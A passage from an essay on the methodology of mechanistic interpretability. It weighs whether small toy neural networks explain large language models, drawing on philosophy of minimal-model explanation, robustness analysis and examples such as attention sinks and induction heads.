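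Simon and colleagues think a theory of deep learning is emerging, which would make more toy models embedded. They admit that the solvable nonlinear models each capture only part of how networks learn, and that no framework yet unifies them. They also expect the eventual theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If so, some toy models may be poor places to test it.

#### Explaining without shared features

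*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) argues that one kind of toy model explains a real system's behaviour through an account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale, which is that the details distinguishing them are irrelevant. For these models, the paper rejects the most natural view, that a toy model explains a real system because the two share the features that matter. Standard examples come from the physics of fluids and phase transitions, where systems with very different small-scale behaviour can follow the same large-scale pattern. Physicists say that such systems belong to one universality class. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* uses this idea to justify explaining a real system with an idealised model when both belong to the same class.

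Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that Batterman and Rice's proposal may reduce to the view it was meant to replace, because belonging to the same universality class looks like a feature that the model and the real system share. Lange also argues that the proposal can't account for why the minimal model explains the real system and not the other way round.

For mechanistic interpretability, the kind of question a researcher asks matters more than this dispute. Suppose she wants to explain why loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/width. If many different networks show this pattern for a common reason, a minimal model may be all she needs. But then she can't infer from the pattern which mechanism a given network uses. Superposition and the averaging of independent errors across a wide network both predict an exponent of 1. The wider the class of systems that behave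 alike, the less their shared behaviour reveals about how any one of them works. A faithful reduction has to share the network's mechanism, so it needs the common features that Batterman and Rice think a minimal model can do without.

#### Do large networks converge?

Simon and colleagues make a related argument about neural networks, citing evidence that different networks end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures, one of them a transformer, produced nearly identical images when started from the same random noise. Networks trained with different data, objectives or even media (images and text) can develop similar representations. Datasets also share properties, such as the power law for word frequencies and structure at several levels. If large models share mechanisms, their behaviour should depend mainly on what they have in common, and a simpler description should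 be possible.

This is less encouraging for toy models than it first appears. Representations become more similar as models get larger and better, so a tiny network may be among the least typical of the group. Simon and colleagues also cite recent work showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured, and they accept that its extent isn't fully known. Two networks with similar representations can also compute with them differently, as the clock and pizza algorithms did with their circles.

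#### Many false models with one result

Another way to gain confidence is to build several toy models with different simplifications and see what they agree on. The ecologist Richard Levins described the hope in 1966: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, distinguish three ways to vary a model. Each has a counterpart in work on neural networks:

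| What varies | Example from Schelling's model or ecology | Example from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The size of the grid | Seeds, widths and sparsity |
| Structure | The rule for when people move | Softmax replaced with ReLU, or random data with word statistics |
| Framework | Equations for whole populations replaced with simulated individuals | A transformer replaced with an image-generating network |

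Agreement between models is weak evidence if they share the same mistake. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this illusory robustness. Houkes and colleagues add that even a result that holds for every setting is evidence about the real system only if there is reason to think one of those settings gives a correct model. For example, the polytopes persisted when sparsity changed, but not under the correlations found in real text.

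A toy result that disappears when the model is changed can be more informative than one that survives. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU in their toy transformer, attention sinks disappeared. This identified softmax as a cause, and researchers could then change the same part in language models. Rerunning the original transformer with 100 seeds would have shown that sinks form reliably, but not what produces them.

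### Are toy models worth the effort?

Toy language models are useful partly because they can contain circuits that recur in larger models. Induction heads are the standard example, and knowing about them also helped researchers understand the circuit that identifies indirect objects. Studying small models can also improve researchers' concepts. Much of the vocabulary for describing attention heads and the residual stream came from studying transformers with at most two layers. It is less clear how often this benefit carries over to larger models, where a technique that works on a tidy two-layer network may give confusing results.

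The usual mistake is to stop at the toy model. Researchers can spend months on an elegant theory of it without planning an experiment to show whether a real language model works the same way. Real models are messy, and the toy model may have left out the part that matters. Several claims in the tally have been available for years and remain untested. A project that aims to explain language models should include at least a small test in a real one from the start.

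Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez defends small experiments in a 2026 position paper, *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, but agrees that a test is needed. Diaz-Rodriguez recommends developing an idea in a simplified setting, working out what signature it should leave in a modern model, and then designing an experiment to look for that signature. For instance, the theory of infinitely wide networks predicts that real networks will behave almost linearly early in training, and more so the wider they are. Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this on image classifiers by running the linear approximation alongside ordinary training.

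Diaz-Rodriguez is also concerned about fairness. Reviewers tend to treat size and complexity as signs of depth, which favours laboratories with large budgets and can keep simple, sharp ideas from being published. This is a reasonable complaint about publishing, but it doesn't make a small experiment better evidence about large models. Diaz-Rodriguez also accepts coarse signatures, such as a quantity that usually increases. These are weak evidence for a particular mechanism, because many quantities increase during training. The controls Diaz-Rodriguez asks for, including changes that should have no effect, are better at distinguishing one mechanism from another.

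In neuroscience, The Transmitter's *Not playing around* makes a similar argument. It points out that networks with one to four neurons can solve many of the simple tasks used in decision-making research, such as pressing a button when a light flashes, and questions the value of modelling such tasks with Centaur, a language model with more than 70 billion parameters. By a rough count of connections, Centaur is ten million times as large as the nervous system of a roundworm, which can also make decisions and learn from rewards.

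The Transmitter also describes a method that grew out of a toy model. Researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives a misleading picture of how a network works. They developed a way to silence combinations of elements and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. The Transmitter adds that if a method fails in a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would vanish at scale. That is often true, but Matryoshka autoencoders failed on independent synthetic features and do well on language models, whose features are related.

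Sceptics argue that some phenomena exist only at scale, and defenders of toy models generally agree. Function-vector heads are a mild example, since they barely appear in the smallest Pythia model.

Another defence of toy models, made in 2026, depends less on whether a particular mechanism carries over. It holds that researchers can learn what it takes to understand a network by studying small ones, much as geneticists studied peas before human heredity. Because a small network has a known task and few parts, researchers can check whether an explanation of it is complete. In a language model, they may only be able to find a plausible explanation that covers most of the evidence.

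The dispute over how networks combine rearrangements supports this defence quite well. There was evidence from interventions for both of the original explanations, and Wu and colleagues could settle much of the dispute only because the networks were small enough for a stricter test. Even their own explanation failed that test for about half of the networks. This is a useful warning to anyone who explains a language model from a few successful interventions, even if no language model ever combines rearrangements in the same way.
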